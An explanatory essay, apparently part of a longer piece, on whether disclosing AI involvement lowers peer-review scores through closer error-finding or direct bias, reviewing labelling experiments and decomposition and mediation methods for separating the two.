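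Participants in these experiments judged code, headlines and short posts, so any conclusion about research papers is tentative. A reviewer with a paper's code and data is in a similar position to the people who repaired Copilot's bugs, but one with only the manuscript has fewer ways to test a suspicion. The details of the label probably matter too. If authors disclose that an AI compiled their reference list, a reviewer knows to look up the references, but if they disclose only that they used AI, the reviewer may become more suspicious of the whole paper without knowing where to start.

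## How errors found become a lower score

A reviewer who finds an extra error still has to decide how much it matters. In the earlier example, each error took half a point off the score, so finding six errors instead of three lowered it from 6.5 to 5.0.

An AI label can connect errors to a low score in other ways. It can lead the reviewer to deduct more for each error. Or the reviewer may settle on a low score after the first page and then list errors to justify it. In that second case, the errors can be real, but they didn't cause the score, and correcting them wouldn't raise it.

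Finding more errors doesn't have to lower a score. A reviewer who normally catches 30% of errors and finds three can infer that the paper contains about ten. A reviewer who checks harder, catches 60% and finds six should also infer about ten, and give the same score. Closer checking therefore lowers scores only if reviewers mark a paper down for the errors they find without allowing for how hard they looked. Most reviewers probably do this, since few know what share of errors they catch.

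### One fake trial with two results

The closest precedent in peer review involved a paper's results rather than an AI label. For *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) invented a clinical trial of antibiotics for preventing infections after surgery. They wrote one version of the manuscript in which one treatment led to fewer infections and another in which the treatments did equally well. The text was otherwise identical, and both versions had five subtle errors planted in the same places, according to Science News' *Journal bias*.

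The researchers randomly assigned one version to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews. The reviewers knew that a test manuscript might arrive at some point that year, but not which one it was. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* (2010) gives the results:

| Average result | Positive version | No-difference version |
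|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewers of the no-difference version found twice as many errors and scored an identical methods section 0.71 points lower. BioMed Central's *Publication bias* (2009), a report on the talk where the team presented the trial, describes the positive version as less carefully scrutinised. That explanation is plausible, but the published results include no measure of reading time or checking. Alternatively, reviewers who found the no-difference version dull might have reported more errors to support a rejection.

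Reviewers of the no-difference version found 0.44 more errors and scored the methods 0.71 points lower. If the extra errors explained the whole drop, each one would have to lower the score by 0.71 / 0.44, or about 1.6 points. At that rate, a reviewer who found none of the planted errors would give the methods 8.9, and one who found all five would give them 0.8. This seems far too harsh for errors that the researchers designed to be subtle. The drop per error would have to be even larger if some of the extra errors were outside the methods section, since those shouldn't affect its score.

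The calculation makes it doubtful that the extra errors explain the whole drop in score, but doesn't rule it out. A reviewer who catches more planted errors may also notice more real weaknesses, which the researchers didn't count. If each extra planted error came with two other faults, the implied deduction would fall to about 0.54 points per fault. The first error may also lower the score much more than later ones, because a reviewer who catches one mistake may stop trusting the methods altogether. The size of the drop is also uncertain. Its p-value of 0.005 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.2 points, so the implied deduction per planted error could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.7 points, even before allowing for uncertainty in the error counts.

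The effect also varied between the journals. In an earlier abstract, in Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board*, the team reported that 98% of reviewers at one journal recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the no-difference version. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, and the difference wasn't significant. An AI label might likewise matter at one venue and hardly at all at another. But the comparison with AI labels is loose, because a trial's result is part of its content. A reviewer has a good reason to look for flaws in a trial that found no difference, since a badly run trial can miss a real difference.

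### Author names that change the verdict but not the errors found

Okike and colleagues (2016) ran a similar trial at one of the same journals, but varied whether reviewers saw the authors' names instead of varying the result. They sent 119 reviewers a fake paper on communication and safety in surgery. Of these, 62 saw the names of well-known authors at prestigious institutions, and 57 saw no names. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't.

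Famous names did not lead reviewers in the trial to miss more of the planted errors, although the trial's plan, in the University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, predicted that they would. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike said that the names raised scores by around one point out of ten, while reviewers who saw the names and those who didn't both found less than one of the five errors on average.

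If error counts varied about as much as in the trial by Emerson and colleagues, the trial by Okike and colleagues had at least a 70% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 errors. That trial is therefore moderately good evidence that information about an author can change a score directly. But Okike and colleagues suggested that reviewers may have focused on larger issues than the planted errors, and a famous name could have made them more forgiving of those issues or less likely to notice them.

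Godlee and colleagues found a similar split at the *BMJ* in 1998, though with the opposite effect on the verdict. Reviewers who saw the authors' names commented on about as many planted weaknesses as those who didn't, but were more likely to recommend rejection. An older Scandinavian experiment looks more like the antibiotics experiment. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News that reviewers rated a paper stronger in English than in their own language, and more often missed the planted errors in the English version.

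### The law-firm memo

The consulting firm Nextions (2014) reported a much larger change in the number of errors found. It sent 60 law-firm partners the same memo by a fictional junior lawyer, Thomas Meyer, and asked them to correct it and rate it from 1 to 5. It told half of them that Meyer was African American and half that he was white. The 53 partners who finished the task gave the memo an average rating of 3.2 when told Meyer was African American and 4.1 when told he was white, according to ABA Journal's *Partners in study gave legal memo a lower rating*.

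The memo had 22 planted errors. Nextions gave averages for three of the four kinds, which the blog post *Proving yet again what we wish to believe* (2014) quotes in full:

| Kind of error | Number planted | Found with "white" author | Found with "African American" author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | 7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Technical writing | 6 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Fact | 5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Nextions concluded that the bias lay entirely in finding the errors, and described the final rating as an unbiased judgment based on the number found (quoted in Turtle Talk's *New Study on Racial Bias in Legal Writing*). This would be a pure case of the scrutiny path, with race in place of an AI label.

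The figures don't fit that conclusion very well. Partners found 10.2 of these 18 errors when they thought the author was white and 14.6 when they thought he was African American. If the 4.4 extra errors explain the whole gap of 0.9 points, each error lowers the score by about 0.2 points. But then a partner who found no errors would have to give the memo 6.2 on a scale that stops at 5. To keep that score at or below 5, each error can lower it by at most 0.09 points, so the extra errors explain at most 0.4 of the 0.9 points.

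Partners would have produced the whole gap if they took off 0.31 points for every spelling or grammar mistake they found and nothing for other errors, but lawyers presumably care about errors of fact. They may also have forgiven the first few errors and punished later ones, or the four errors of analysis, for which Nextions gave no averages, may account for the rest of the gap. We can't tell which explanation is right without the individual ratings.

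The report is weak evidence in other ways. Nextions published it without peer review, and readers commenting on The Faculty Lounge's *Race And Perceptions Of Legal Writing Quality* (2014) complained that they could find no underlying data or standard deviations. No partner received the memo without the author's race stated, so it is unclear whether partners were harder on one author or easier on the other. The results also include no count of false alarms.

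### The same mistake by a machine and by a person

To measure how much an error lowers people's opinion of its source, researchers can make sure that people know about the error and vary only who made it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) did this with forecasts, in a paper that popularised the term *algorithm aversion*. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, people who had seen identical errors abandoned an algorithm more readily than a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was better. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a single mistake looks like proof that the machine doesn't work.

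Later results are more mixed. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on how people adopt generative AI, notes that reactions to algorithms' errors depend on the task, the user's experience and how easily people can verify the output. Choosing a forecaster also differs from scoring a paper, because the choice depends on what the forecaster will do next. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, cites two studies in which patients felt that a person could learn from a mistake but an AI could not. That belief is a reason to avoid an AI doctor, but it doesn't justify taking more points off a finished paper.

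A larger deduction for an error can make sense if the error suggests that there are others. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a tutoring experiment, one student blamed an AI's grading mistake on its limited memory, while another attributed a grading mistake to human fallibility. These are only two students, but reviewers may reason in the same way. They may treat an invented reference in a colleague's paper as a slip, but doubt the whole reference list if the paper is an AI's.

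In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to reviewing. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw all the comments under a single label or with no label. The sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84, but ratings of the fallacious ones differed by label.

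| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments | Approximate cost of a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 0.5 points |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.5 points |
| None | 2.40 | 1.4 points |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.3 points |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.3 points |

A fallacy lowered the score nearly three times as much under the AI label as under the human label, but about as much as under no label. Participants were lenient toward people rather than especially harsh toward AI. For fallacious comments, comparing the AI label only with the human label would give a score gap of 0.82 points, while comparing it with blind ratings would give −0.13.

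However, the labels may have changed how many fallacies participants noticed rather than how much each noticed fallacy lowered the rating. Participants didn't mark the fallacies, so a generous rating could mean that they missed one or that they noticed it and forgave it. Those who saw either of the two human-led labels finished about three minutes sooner than the rest, or six seconds sooner per comment, which suggests that they missed more.

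The ratings of sound comments are evidence that participants did not simply use errors to justify a bad impression they had already formed of AI comments. If they had, the sound comments should have lost points too. But Nahar and colleagues had introduced participants to logical fallacies beforehand, and half of the comments contained one. Reviewers who aren't told what to look for may rely more on first impressions.

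When a person works with an AI, it is less clear whether a mistake will lower trust in the person, the AI or both. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which human advisers worked either alone or with an AI assistant. Mistakes lowered trust in the advisers, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly with whether or how the AI was involved. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged experts who had AI support. An expert's mistake significantly reduced trust in the expert but not in the AI, although the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed.

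Judges seem to fare worse. The review *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* cites experiments in which people blamed a judge more for a sentencing mistake if the judge had used AI advice. People may expect judges to think for themselves, but see consulting software as part of an adviser's job. If so, how much an error lowers an AI-assisted paper's score will depend on which tasks reviewers think the authors should have done themselves. An AI's mistake in the main argument might lower the score more than the same mistake in a routine piece of code.

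### Lower ratings for the author but not the work

If an AI label lowers scores because reviewers find more errors, they should rate the work lower. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which the label mainly lowered ratings of the author. Engineers reviewed identical code, and some were told that its author had used AI. According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the 1,026 participants rated the author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale when told about the AI use and 6.80 otherwise. Their ratings of the code's quality, 6.90 and 7.02, did not differ significantly (p = 0.265). The competence penalty was 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male authors.

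Finding bugs would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because bugs should lower ratings of the code more than ratings of the author. More likely, reviewers gave the author less credit for work they thought a machine had done. How much this matters in peer review depends on what reviewers have to assess. Journals ask them mainly about the paper, but funders often ask about the applicant as well.

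Even the penalty for authors may fade as AI use becomes normal. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, note that only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves imposed the penalty in the experiment by Acar and colleagues. They then ran an experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Stating that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they made.

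Some engineers may have overlooked the statement, which was part of a short message describing the code. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the statement said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not.

The same experiment also varied the author's job title, and this did change the ratings. Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer rather than a very senior one, but they didn't leave more comments. They seem to have given lower scores without finding more errors. This isn't conclusive, because Butler and colleagues counted comments rather than the planted bugs that engineers identified, and one comment about a serious bug can matter more than three about variable names.

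Reviewers can also spend more effort without changing the score. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Yabesi and colleagues in which an author's seniority changed how long students spent reviewing the code, but not how they rated its quality.

### A provisional score before the errors

Emerson and colleagues compared finished reviews, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers found the errors or decided on the low score first. An experimenter could find out by asking reviewers to give a provisional score after a quick first read, then mark errors, then give a final score. The table continues the example in which an error normally lowers the score by half a point.

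| Reviewer | Provisional score | Errors reported | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 8.0 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Label, finds more errors | 8.0 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Label, charges more per error | 8.0 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Label, looks for justification | 5.0 | 6 | 5.0 |

All three reviewers who saw the label give a final score of 5, but they reach it in different ways. If the label lowers scores by leading reviewers to find more errors, the gap between their scores and those of reviewers who didn't see it should appear only after they start marking errors. If they are justifying a first impression, the gap should exist from the start, and the errors should hardly change the score. Real reviewers will probably do some of both, so an experimenter would need to compare group averages.

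However, a low provisional score doesn't prove prejudice, because a reviewer who expects an AI's paper to contain errors may take off points in advance. To tell this from prejudice, the experimenter could include a paper with no planted errors. If a careful check of that paper turns up nothing, a reviewer who was only anticipating errors should raise the score, while a prejudiced one should leave it low.

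Asking for a provisional score could also change the outcome, because people like to be consistent. A reviewer who has written down a 5 may then look for errors that justify it. The experimenter can check for this by asking only a random half of the reviewers for a provisional score and comparing the final scores and error counts of the two halves.

Researchers could also reveal the label only after reviewers have marked the errors and given a score. If reviewers can't return to the paper, a later drop in the score can't come from finding new errors, though it could come from deducting more for the errors they already found. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites a study of this kind with pictures, in which people lowered a blind rating after learning that an AI had made the image. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) used a similar order for text and had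 readers judge the author's competence and honesty before and after the disclosure. However, participants can easily guess the purpose of this design, and some may change their rating because they think they are supposed to.

Reviewers could also list the errors before giving any score. Leysen and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the two orders, using AI reviewers. When a statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, the reviewer called Argon took off 0.48 points if it gave a rating straight away and 0.32 if it wrote a review first. For Sonnet, the penalty fell from 0.19 to 0.13. If people behave similarly, journals could reduce the effect of first impressions by asking for the errors first.

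## Dividing a score gap between errors found and harsher judgment

Suppose two groups of reviewers score the same paper, and only one group sees an AI label. That group scores the paper 0.8 points lower on average and finds more errors. If the experimenters know how many real errors each reviewer found, they can estimate how much of the 0.8 points comes from the extra errors and how much from harsher judgment.

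### Splitting the gap

The simplest model of a review is a straight line:

score = a − bE

E is the number of *verified errors* the reviewer found, meaning errors someone else has confirmed are real. b is the number of points a reviewer deducts for each verified error, and a is the score a reviewer gives after finding no verified errors. Experimenters can estimate a and b for each group by plotting every reviewer's score against E and fitting a line through the points.

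The published averages from the fake antibiotics trial couldn't show how much each error lowered the score. A group's average score and average error count give only one point on a graph of score against errors, and many lines with different slopes pass through it.

In this example, the label changes all three quantities:

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no errors found (a) | 7.0 | 6.8 |
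| Price of an error (b) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average number of errors found (E) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Average score (a − bE) | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Using 0 for the group without a label and 1 for the group with one, the gap is:

gap = (a₀ − b₀E₀) − (a₁ − b₁E₁) = (a₀ − a₁) + (b₁E₁ − b₀E₀)

The starting score accounts for 0.2 points. The other 0.6 points come from larger deductions, which rise from 0.6 to 1.2 points because reviewers find more errors and also charge more for each. Adding and subtracting b₀E₁ separates the two causes:

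gap = (a₀ − a₁) + b₀(E₁ − E₀) + (b₁ − b₀)E₁

0.8 = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2

The lower starting score accounts for 0.2 points of the gap, the extra errors found for 0.4, and the larger deduction per error for 0.2. The starting score and the deduction per error both belong to the direct path, so by this calculation the scrutiny path accounts for half of the gap.

But this version values the extra errors at 0.5 points each, the price that reviewers charge without a label. Valuing them at the labelled price of 0.6 is just as legitimate:

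gap = (a₀ − a₁) + b₁(E₁ − E₀) + (b₁ − b₀)E₀

0.8 = 0.2 + 0.48 + 0.12

Now the scrutiny path accounts for 60% of the gap, although the reviews are the same. The disputed 0.08 points are the 0.8 extra errors multiplied by the extra 0.1 points deducted per error. They exist only because the label increased both the number of errors found and the deduction for each, so they don't clearly belong to either effect.

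The better choice depends on what the experimenters want to know. Reviewers who saw the label deducted 0.6 points per error, so their scores would have been 0.48 points higher if they had found only 1.2 errors. Reviewers who didn't see it would have given scores 0.40 points lower if they had found 2.0 errors.

### Where the method comes from

Demographers and economists have used this kind of calculation for decades. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces it to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa. Two populations can have different death rates because one is older or because people of the same age die at different rates, and Kitagawa showed how to calculate how much each contributes to the difference. In 1973, the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately published a regression version, which became known as the *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*.

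Economists often use this method to study pay. Men and women may earn different amounts because they differ in education and experience, or because employers reward the same education differently. In peer review, the number of errors found corresponds to years of education, and the points deducted for each error correspond to the extra pay for each year.

The choice between 50% and 60% is also an old problem. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, notes that Oaxaca called it an "index number problem". Kitagawa's main method averaged the two groups, which here gives a deduction of 0.55 points per error and a scrutiny share of 55%. Another version of the method reports the disputed 0.08 points separately.

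Wage studies often treat the part of a gap that education and experience can't explain as discrimination. Jann warns that this part also includes the effects of anything the researchers didn't measure. In peer review, a lower starting score might reflect dislike of AI, or reviewers who saw the label might have noticed a dull research question or a weak comparison that nobody counted as an error.

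Different kinds of error also need separate counts. Suppose a major error lowers the score by 1 point and a minor one by 0.1. If the 0.8 extra errors consist of 0.2 major and 0.6 minor ones, they account for only 0.26 points of the gap, not 0.4.

A straight line can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose all reviewers start at 7, take off 1 point for the first error and take off 0.25 for each later one. Without a label, half find no errors and half find one, for an average score of 6.5. With a label, half find one and half find two, for an average of 5.875. The label changed only the number of errors found, so the scrutiny path accounts for the whole 0.625-point gap.

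Straight lines fitted to these reviews would show a loss of 1 point per error without the label and 0.25 points per error with it. The scrutiny path would then seem to account for 160% of the gap using the first figure or 40% using the second. Comparing reviewers who found the same number of errors avoids this mistake, because those who found exactly one gave the paper a 6 whether or not they saw the label. Kitagawa compared people in the same age group for a similar reason.

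### What would happen to a paper without errors

Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, explain a method with four parts, developed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Applied to the example, it gives:

| Part of the gap | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lower starting score | a₀ − a₁ | 0.20 |
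| Higher price for errors that reviewers would have found anyway | (b₁ − b₀)E₀ | 0.12 |
| Higher price for the extra errors | (b₁ − b₀)(E₁ − E₀) | 0.08 |
| Extra errors at the usual price | b₀(E₁ − E₀) | 0.40 |

If the paper had no errors, only the lower starting score would remain, and the gap would shrink from 0.8 to 0.2 points. An author who corrected every error before submitting could therefore remove 75% of the gap, even though extra errors account for only 50% or 60% of it. The rest of the improvement comes from harsher reviewers having no errors to deduct points for.

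Percentages are misleading when the two parts of the gap have opposite signs. Suppose the label leads reviewers to find more errors, which lowers the score by 0.4 points, but also makes them more lenient, which raises it by 0.35 points. The gap is then only 0.05 points, and the extra errors account for 800% of it. Reporting each part in points avoids this problem.

The parts also need margins of error. Jann found that most studies using the method left these out. Suppose each group has 100 reviewers, and the number of errors they find varies as much as in the *BMJ* trial, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The 95% interval for a difference of 0.8 errors then runs from about 0.3 to 1.3. Even if the experimenters knew that each error lowered the score by exactly 0.5 points, the extra errors could account for about 0.14 to 0.66 points.

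### Mediation analysis and its main assumption

The calculation so far is arithmetic and doesn't prove that finding another error would make a reviewer lower the score by b points. *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026) notes that, unlike mediation analysis, an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition doesn't assume that one variable comes before another in a causal chain.

*Mediation analysis* is a set of methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a *mediator*. Here the cause is the label, the mediator is the number of errors found, and the outcome is the score. *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) defines the effect through the mediator as the change in the outcome if only the mediator changed. In this case, it is how much a reviewer's score would change if the reviewer still saw the label but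 found only the errors they would have found without it.

Nobody can observe that score. A reviewer who sees the label finds however many errors they find, and the experimenters never learn how many the same reviewer would have found otherwise. They have to estimate the missing score from other reviewers, which requires two assumptions that Imai and colleagues call *sequential ignorability*:

- Whether a reviewer sees the label is unrelated to how many errors they would find or how they would score the paper.
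- Among reviewers with the same label and the same measured characteristics, the number of errors found is as good as random.

Assigning the label by a coin toss satisfies the first assumption but not the second, because the experimenters don't choose how many errors each reviewer finds. If something they haven't measured affects both the number of errors found and the score, the split can be wrong.

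A reviewer's sternness is one example. Suppose half of the reviewers in each group are lenient and half are stern. Stern reviewers find two more errors than lenient ones and start from a score of 7 instead of 8. The label makes every reviewer find one more error, which lowers the score by 0.2 points, and it also directly lowers the score by another 0.6 points.

| Reviewer | Label | Errors found | Score |
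|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | None | 1 | 7.8 |
| Stern | None | 3 | 6.4 |
| Lenient | AI | 2 | 7.0 |
| Stern | AI | 4 | 5.6 |

The scrutiny path accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.8-point gap, or 25%. Within each group, reviews with two more errors have scores 1.4 points lower, so an analyst who doesn't know which reviewers are stern would estimate that each error lowers the score by 0.7 points. Reviewers find one more error under the label, and the analyst would therefore attribute 0.7 of the 0.8 points, or about 88%, to that extra error.

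Controlling for errors is misleading here because it compares different kinds of reviewers. The reviewer who found two errors under the label is lenient and gave the paper a 7.0. Without the label, the fitted score for two errors is 7.1, halfway between a lenient reviewer's score and a stern reviewer's. The first reviewer's leniency hides most of the label's direct penalty, so an analyst could easily mistake prejudice for careful checking.

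The analysis can also err in the other direction and understate how much of the score gap comes from heavier scrutiny. Specialists may find more errors than other reviewers but score the paper higher because they appreciate the topic. The estimated score reduction per error would then be too small.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by having every reviewer assess a different, unlabelled paper beforehand, then comparing reviewers who were about equally stern. But this adjustment won't work for anything the label itself changes. If a label irritates some reviewers, their irritation may lead them to find more errors and also to lower the score for other reasons. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, explain that the usual direct and indirect effects require an extra assumption, which here means that the label changes nothing else that affects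 both the errors found and the score. Ordinary adjustment wouldn't solve the problem even if experimenters measured irritation.

The timing of measurements also matters, because a reviewer can settle on a low score before searching for faults. Schuler and colleagues cite a review in which more than half of mediation studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time.

The choice between 50% and 60% arises here too, and Schuler and colleagues pass on advice to base it on the research question. In the original example, the version that gives 60% suits researchers who ask whether the label works partly by leading reviewers to find more errors. The version that gives 50% suits those who already accept that it does and ask whether the label also has a direct effect. Researchers with no preference should report both.

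### How much hidden sternness would change the answer

No test can show that the second assumption is true, because it concerns influences that nobody measured. Researchers can instead calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn their result. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proposes a method for this kind of calculation, called a *sensitivity analysis*.

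The analysis uses ρ, the correlation between the unexplained variation in errors found (the mediator) and in scores (the outcome). If nothing hidden affects both, ρ is zero. If some reviewers are sterner than the researchers realise, they will tend to find more errors and give lower scores than expected, so ρ will be negative.

Imai, Keele and Tingley applied the method to an experiment with 1,801 unemployed people, some of whom attended job-search workshops. The workshops lowered depression by an estimated 0.047 points on a five-point scale, although the 95% interval included zero. About a third of this, 0.016 points, seemed to come from greater confidence in looking for work. But that part would be zero if ρ were −0.165 or −0.245, depending on the version of the mediated effect. In another study they mention, ρ would have to be 0.48 for the mediated effect to be zero.

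A review experiment could be just as fragile. In the original example, each error appears to lower the score by 0.5 points. If hidden sternness accounts for 0.2 of those points, the true effect is 0.3 points per error, and the part of the gap due to extra errors falls from 0.4 to 0.24 points. Few researchers check for this. Schuler and colleagues cite two reviews in which fewer than 5% of mediation studies included any sensitivity analysis. A stronger remedy is to randomise what reviewers find as well as whether they see the label.

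### Why reading time can't replace errors found

Reading time is a poor mediator because reviewers don't deduct points for how long they spend reading. Experimenters may still be tempted to use it because it is easier to record than errors.

In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, a test manager who trusted AI-written code more than human-written code reported paying little attention to it when short of time. The test manager still spent more time looking at the code labelled as AI-written, as did other participants with relatively high trust in AI. Extra viewing time can therefore have causes other than suspicion.

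Review time may also depend more on the work's readability than on its correctness. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which logical errors in code did not affect total review time, while reviewers had shorter eye fixations on code with less nesting. A correct but convoluted proof could take longer to review than a clear one with a mistake.

Measuring scrutiny by reading time instead of errors found can distort the split in either direction. If a label leads reviewers to look up references instead of rereading the introduction, they might find three fake references in the same total time. An analysis based on time would then attribute the whole drop in score to prejudice. If the label confuses some reviewers about who did what, they might read for longer and give lower scores because they dislike being confused. The same analysis would attribute that drop to closer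 checking, though nobody found an error.

Time is still worth recording because it helps show whether reviewers who found more errors worked longer or just looked in better places.

### Checking reported errors without knowing the label

Some reported faults won't be real, and counting them as errors found can overstate how much of the gap the scrutiny path explains. Suppose all reviewers start at 7 and take off half a point for every complaint, valid or not. Without a label, they make two valid complaints and one false one, for a score of 5.5. With a label, they make two valid complaints and three false ones, for a score of 4.5. The label didn't help anyone find a real error, so the scrutiny path explains none of the one-point gap. Experimenters who count every complaint as an error found would attribute the whole gap to it.

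Someone therefore has to check each complaint without knowing whether the reviewer saw the label. Suppose reviewers in both groups report an average of 1.2 clear errors and two debatable ones. If a judge who distrusts AI and knows which reviewers saw the label rejects all the debatable complaints about unlabelled work but accepts 40% of those about labelled work, the average error counts will be 1.2 for unlabelled work and 2.0 for labelled work. These counts match the original example, even though the whole difference comes from the judge's decisions.

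Hiding the label from judges takes some work because reviewers may mention it, as some did in the experiment at Microsoft. Experimenters could copy the complaints from both groups into one list, remove any reference to AI and shuffle them. If reviewers in both groups make the same complaint, the judges should rule on it only once.

Planted errors make many of these decisions easier. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes an audit of AI reviewers that used contradictions, such as a number in the abstract that conflicts with a table, a reversed conclusion, or an incorrect description of a figure. A judge can confirm such errors from the reviewed paper, with little room for opinion. But these errors cover only part of what reviewers look for. A reviewer who is good at spotting contradictions may not be good at noticing that an experiment lacks a proper control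 group.

### When the count is wrong

E is wrong when a reviewer noticed an error but didn't write it down, when the judge wrongly rejected a valid complaint, or when the experimenters counted only planted errors and the reviewer also found others. An error the reviewer never noticed doesn't make E wrong, because it couldn't have affected their score.

Random mistakes in the error count usually make the scrutiny path look too small, because they lower the estimated score penalty per error. Schuler and colleagues give the example of a mediator measured with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in the measurement is real. In a simple linear model, the estimated effect through the mediator is then about 20% too small.

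In the original example, this would reduce the part of the gap due to extra errors from 0.40 to 0.32 points. The total gap would stay the same, because the average scores are still right. The other 0.08 points would be attributed to the direct path, making reviewers look more prejudiced than they are.

Researchers can correct this mistake if they know the reliability. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) gives a correction for linear models, which divides the estimated indirect effect by the reliability and subtracts the result from the total effect to get the direct effect. Here 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40, which leaves 0.40 points for the direct path. Researchers could estimate reliability by having two judges independently count the errors mentioned in the same reviews, but this wouldn't reveal errors that reviewers noticed and didn't mention.

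Missing many of the errors that reviewers found has a larger effect. Suppose the experimenters record a random half of them, so the averages fall from 1.2 and 2.0 to 0.6 and 1.0. If the true counts follow a *Poisson distribution*, as counts of independent chance events do, the fitted score drop per error stays at 0.5 points. Because the difference in recorded errors has halved, the part of the score gap attributed to extra errors falls from 0.4 to 0.2 points.

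The same problem arises in medicine. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review, describes how Jackson and colleagues studied whether medical events explained a difference in deaths between patients on different types of antipsychotic drug. They worried that their records missed some events, so they repeated the analysis assuming that the records had captured between 75% and 25% of them. For some kinds of event, the share of the difference that the events explained grew as the assumed percentage captured fell.

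These examples assume that the error count is equally unreliable with and without the label. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (2024) notes that when mistakes differ between groups, the bias can go in unexpected directions. Suppose every reviewer notices two errors. Those who don't see the label write down 60% of them, and those who see it write down all of them to support a low score. The counts are again 1.2 and 2.0, even though the label didn't lead anyone to notice more errors. Asking every reviewer to list all the errors they noticed, however small, would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

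### What the combined results suggest

An experiment that records reading times, verified errors, false alarms and scores can rule out some explanations before anyone fits a regression line. The number of papers affected also helps, because a lower starting score should affect almost every paper, while finding extra errors should mainly lower the scores of papers that contain many.

Leysen and colleagues found that when a paper stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, the expected rating from one of their AI reviewers, Jev, fell for 144 of 150 papers. The expected rating averages over the ratings Jev might give, and the average drop was 0.44 points. Such a consistent drop looks like a lower starting score, although closer scrutiny could also lower most ratings, since most papers probably contain some errors. Jev's single most likely rating fell by only 0.11 points, so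 an experimenter who recorded only whole-number ratings might miss a small penalty on most of the papers.

The table compares reviewers who see an AI label with those who don't. Its explanations are the most likely ones, but they aren't proven. Where hits and false alarms both rise, d′ helps show whether reviewers have become better at detecting errors or just more willing to complain.

| Reading time | Hits | False alarms | Score | Likely explanation |
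|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | More | Same | Lower | Closer checking found real errors. If the score fell by more than those errors normally cost, the label also had a direct effect. |
| Same | More | Same | Lower | Reviewers looked in better places or used faster checks. |
| Longer | Same | Same | Lower | The extra time found nothing, so the penalty is probably direct. |
| Same | Same | Same | Lower | Reviewers started from a lower score or charged more for each error. |
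| Same or longer | More | More | Lower | Reviewers became readier to complain, with or without better checking. |
| Same or longer | Same | More | Lower | Suspicion produced false complaints, or reviewers wanted to justify a low score. |
| Shorter | Fewer | Same or fewer | Lower | Reviewers dismissed the paper without checking it properly. |
| Longer | More | Same | Same | Reviewers didn't charge for the extra errors, or greater leniency cancelled them out. |
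| Longer | Same | Same | Same | The label caused curiosity, confusion or fruitless checking, with no effect on the score. |

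## Experiments that separate closer checking from bias

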